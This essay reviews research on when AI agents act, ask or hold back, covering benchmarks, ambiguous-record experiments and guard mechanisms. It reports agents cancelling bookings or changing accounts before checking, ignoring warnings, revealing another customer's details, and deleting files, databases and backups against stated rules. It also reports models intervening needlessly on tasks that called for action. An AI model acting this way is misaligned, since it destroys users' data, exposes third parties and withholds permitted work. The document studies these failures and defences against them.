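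When each planet gave a reward 25% of the time, the models at temperature 0 chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. Raising the temperature changed this less than one might expect. A learning model fitted to the choices showed slow updating and almost deterministic choice at nearly every setting.

This rigidity did little harm in these games. Staying on one of two equally good planets loses nothing. When one planet paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models earned about 73 to 74 rewards at their best settings, against an expected 75 for a player who knew which planet was better. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment measures choices made without written reasoning.

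The main exception was Gemini-2.5 at temperature 2. It switched planets after 51% of its losses and earned only about 50 rewards, as many as it would by choosing at random. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which could directly account for only about two lost rewards. The extra randomness made the model leave a good option without directing it towards what it knew least about.

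### Cancelling first and checking later

An agent in a bandit problem can choose again in the next round, but an agent that cancels a flight may be unable to get the booking back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back in such cases, using 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should act in one, but in the other it should refuse or ask because of a missing fact, a contradiction or a failed tool. It earns credit only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

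Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed both tasks in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but 59.1% of those that called for restraint.

One request was to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Cancelling early gained them nothing and lost the option of keeping the original flight. A dual planner would check whether it could make the new booking before cancelling, because searching leaves the old booking in place.

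Agents sometimes commit early even when they have information that should stop them. In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the warning in a tool result and went ahead anyway. *AgentAbstain* also compared tasks that change something, such as sending money, with tasks that only ask for a report. The models refused about equally often in both (63% and 62%), so they were no more cautious when a mistake could have lasting effects.

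Greater ability to finish tasks didn't bring better restraint. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. This fits the explanation from training, since developers can evidently shift the balance in either direction. All 17 models are older than the newest ones in the experiments that follow.

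*From Evidence to Action* (2026) finds the same weakness. In ten combinations of models and agent software, failures often came from incomplete investigation or premature action. Once an agent had the evidence it needed, it usually carried out the action correctly. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) gives an example from a test in which researchers hid some of the evidence. An agent exported records from three customers before it recovered the authorization, which covered only two of those customers.

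### One record in view and another out of sight

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of what makes agents commit. A typical request was to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent could search, open a record and take one irreversible action. Two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied only how much of this ambiguity the search revealed. They used 16 such tasks, ran 36 earlier agents 80 times each in most conditions, and tested three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) separately.

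| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

No agent could have done well in the second row without asking every time. If everything an agent can read is the same in a world with one record and a world with two, it must act equally often in both until it asks a question. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any agent. The two identical levers present the same difficulty.

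In the fourth row, the earlier agents had evidence of a second reservation and could have opened it with one more search, but they cancelled the one in view in 54% of runs. When asked separately, most agents could correctly report how many reservations there were, and most of those still cancelled in at least a quarter of their runs. So they hadn't missed the second record, but knowing about it often didn't change what they did.

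A fixed habit of finishing can't fully explain this, because the same agents mostly stopped when they could see both records. One model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record in fewer than 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in more than 90% at high effort. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of runs when there were two records, but still acted almost every time when there was only one. Its training was the same at both effort levels, so the difference came from how much it reasoned before acting.

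Adding one line to the instructions, which limited the agent to what the user's words authorized, cut acting in the fourth row from 54% to 9%. But it also made most agents act much less when only one record existed. In the third row, the newest models likewise held back nearly as often when the record in view was the only one as when there were others, because they couldn't tell the two cases apart from the note.

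What users say can also mislead an agent or make it more cautious. When a user wrongly said that a record was empty, agents acted 28% of the time, compared with 67% when the user said nothing. When a user wrongly said that only one reservation matched, agents acted 78% of the time, compared with 65%. The agents seemed to check claims about the record they were about to change, but to accept claims about records they hadn't opened.

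To test the effect of this in a more realistic setting, Zhao and colleagues changed tau-bench, a simulated retail help desk, by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. The benchmark's search tool returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

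This overstates the risk from ordinary search tools. Of the real tools examined that limit their results, about two in five give no sign that more records exist. But nearly all of them return at least ten records, enough to show both customers.

### Needless questions and costly looking

An agent that asks about every uncertainty is timid. Suppose an agent is helping some friends choose an apartment, and one of them hasn't said whether price or distance matters more. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent can choose it without asking, as a dual planner would.

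In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 4,320 problems of this kind. Half called for action and half for an intervention, meaning a question or a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra made the right type of decision in about 93% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems that called for action. It intervened needlessly, or gave no usable answer, on about 14% of those problems, but missed fewer than 1% of the cases that called for intervention. Claude 5 Sonnet had the same bias, with 468 of its 551 errors on problems that called for action.

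Some of this timidity came from the wording of the task. In a second experiment with 540 matched pairs, Li and colleagues spelled out what each type of answer had to contain. The problems were the same, but GPT-6 Astra's rate of success on both sides of a pair rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. The scoring program could read its answers under both wordings, so formatting alone doesn't explain the improvement. Someone who saw only the first result could mistake a response to unclear instructions for a general tendency to ask too much.

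Looking something up can also do harm, although this is rarer. An agent can always ignore what it learns, but the act of looking may have side effects. For example, a laboratory test can use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) introduces a testbed in which reading a record can remove an option.

In one of its stories, a dance troupe needs a dragon head, and there is a 30% chance that someone loaded it onto the van on Saturday. The agent can travel back once to load it, but it cannot change any fact it has already read. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. If the agent loads the head without looking at the photo, it is certain to succeed. If it looks first, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head still in the hall and can no longer load it, so its overall chance of success falls to 30%.

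In the 30 worlds with such a trap, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 67% of episodes, compared with 91% for the optimal policy. It read the harmful record in 56% of episodes. Without the rule against changing what they had read, Sonnet and the optimal policy both succeeded in 94%. DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in only 4% of episodes and succeeded in 89%.

Sonnet understood the rule but didn't use that knowledge before reading. After reading a record that blocked the change it needed, it either gave up the change or nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail. Adding a sentence to the rule saying that reading can make some changes impossible roughly halved its harmful reads. Placing the same reminder under every record cut them to 1%, although the reminder didn't identify the dangerous records. Sonnet still read the useful records in those worlds, so the reminder hadn't just made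 it read less.

Zhang acknowledges that the worlds are small and artificial, and that real tasks seldom make it so clear what an agent gives up by looking, but the experiment still distinguishes knowing a rule from planning with it.

### Two deletions

Users who lost data to agents have described similar mistakes. In an incident that the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page dates to 21 July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Each move then overwrote the previously moved file, leaving only the last one.

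Slashdot quotes the agent's explanation to Gupta that the command "likely failed silently". The agent wrote this afterwards by reviewing its commands, so it is a plausible reconstruction, not a record of what caused the choice. The actions alone are enough to show the mistake, because the agent began moving files without first listing the new folder. That check would have taken a moment and exposed the error while every file was still intact.

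In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems, and deleted everything behind the course platform. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mistake real systems for duplicates that it could safely delete. The database held years of course data, which Grigorev restored.

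In that case, the wrong belief came from the setup as well as the model. The command fit the software's description of the system, but neither the agent nor its user checked that description against the live system before deleting anything.

Other deletions may have a different cause. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a company founder posting as lifeof_jer reports that a coding agent deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. That sounds more like a failure to follow instructions than a mistaken belief, though this explanation, too, came afterwards. These accounts come from the people affected and don't show how often such failures happen.

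### Getting an agent to ask at the right time

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that designers should give agents ways to improve their evidence before they make a decision. An agent can look for missing facts, rearrange the facts it has so that it can compare them, or probe a system to see how it responds. It also has to recognize when it needs to do one of these.

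One approach is to have the agent state its uncertainty before each action, but a single confidence score is a poor guide because an agent may be unsure for different reasons. A shopping agent should choose carefully when many similar shirts match a detailed request, but it should ask when the user never gave a size. A single score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the agent has, just as a total spread doesn't separate noise from ignorance.

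Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore asks the model to rate both its confidence in the action and how much of the request remains unspecified. When the second rating passes a threshold, the software makes the agent ask the user. In simulated household tasks, half of which left out something important, this improved the F1 score for asking by 73% over a single confidence score and by 36% over a method that also let the agent remember its earlier confidence scores. F1 is high only if the agent asks most of the questions it needs to and few that it doesn't. These are relative gains averaged over five models, four of which did best with the two ratings.

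The method needs only a change to the prompt, but it relies on the model's own estimates, and Matsnev notes that such agents tend to be overconfident. It also measures doubt about the request, whereas in Gupta's case the request was clear and the false belief was about the state of the computer.

### Labelling actions by whether anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 to R4, by how reversible they are, regardless of how confident the agent is. R0 covers calls that only read. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and after an R2 action it can do so apart from a limited difference that its user accepts. Destructive operations within a closed system are R3 by default. R4 includes sending information to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognize. Calls to the same tool can fall into different classes depending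 on their details. By default, the software asks a person to approve anything from R2 upwards.

They labelled 536 tools. About 62% were in R0 and 21% in R4, so most of the tools would never need a person's approval. To estimate the effect of the labels, they checked which calls the software would have stopped in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. In the 29 of these runs where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the software would have stopped it every time, while a simpler rule that asks before every change would have stopped it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

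All 11 extra cases, however, came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, so the replay provides little evidence of how much the finer classes add. It also tested attacks rather than mistaken beliefs, and it counted calls that the software would have paused without measuring whether the pauses would prevent harm. Harmless runs averaged about 1.6 approval requests each, which could lead people to approve them without reading.

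The labels can also be wrong, and a wrong label can make an irreversible action look safe, as the robot's mistake about the blue paint did. A human reviewer, who mostly approved ratings suggested by an AI, agreed with the original label for 75 of 148 tools. In one test, the standard way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, failed to restore an unfinished merge. In another, restoring a file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later work.

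### Checks before the agent commits

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put a check between the agent's decision and the tool. It blocks a call if required information is missing, if the agent hasn't confirmed the state the action depends on, or if nobody has authorized the action. The agent then asks for the missing item, makes one limited attempt to confirm the facts, or hands the task to a person. Such a check could have caught Gupta's missing folder if someone had listed the folder's existence as a condition for moving files.

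In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability was between 75% and 92% in scenarios where the agent had permission to act. Stricter settings would prevent more useful work. Whether it is acceptable to let through roughly one hazardous action in ten depends on how much damage the agent can do.

A check can be more precise if it requires the fact that distinguishes the possibilities. In the retail experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the faulty search with one that returned no account until the customer's street matched. For a truthful customer who knew the street, this made changes to the wrong account impossible. Agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as the 66.0% they completed when only one customer had that name.

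Showing agents both accounts worked less well. They were much less likely to change the wrong account without raising any doubt, but they often read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and in 30% to 39% of conversations they then revealed the other customer's details. With the street check, agents never received those details. However, the check works only if the customer can answer, and anyone else who knows the street can pass it, so a real shop would also have to confirm the customer's identity.
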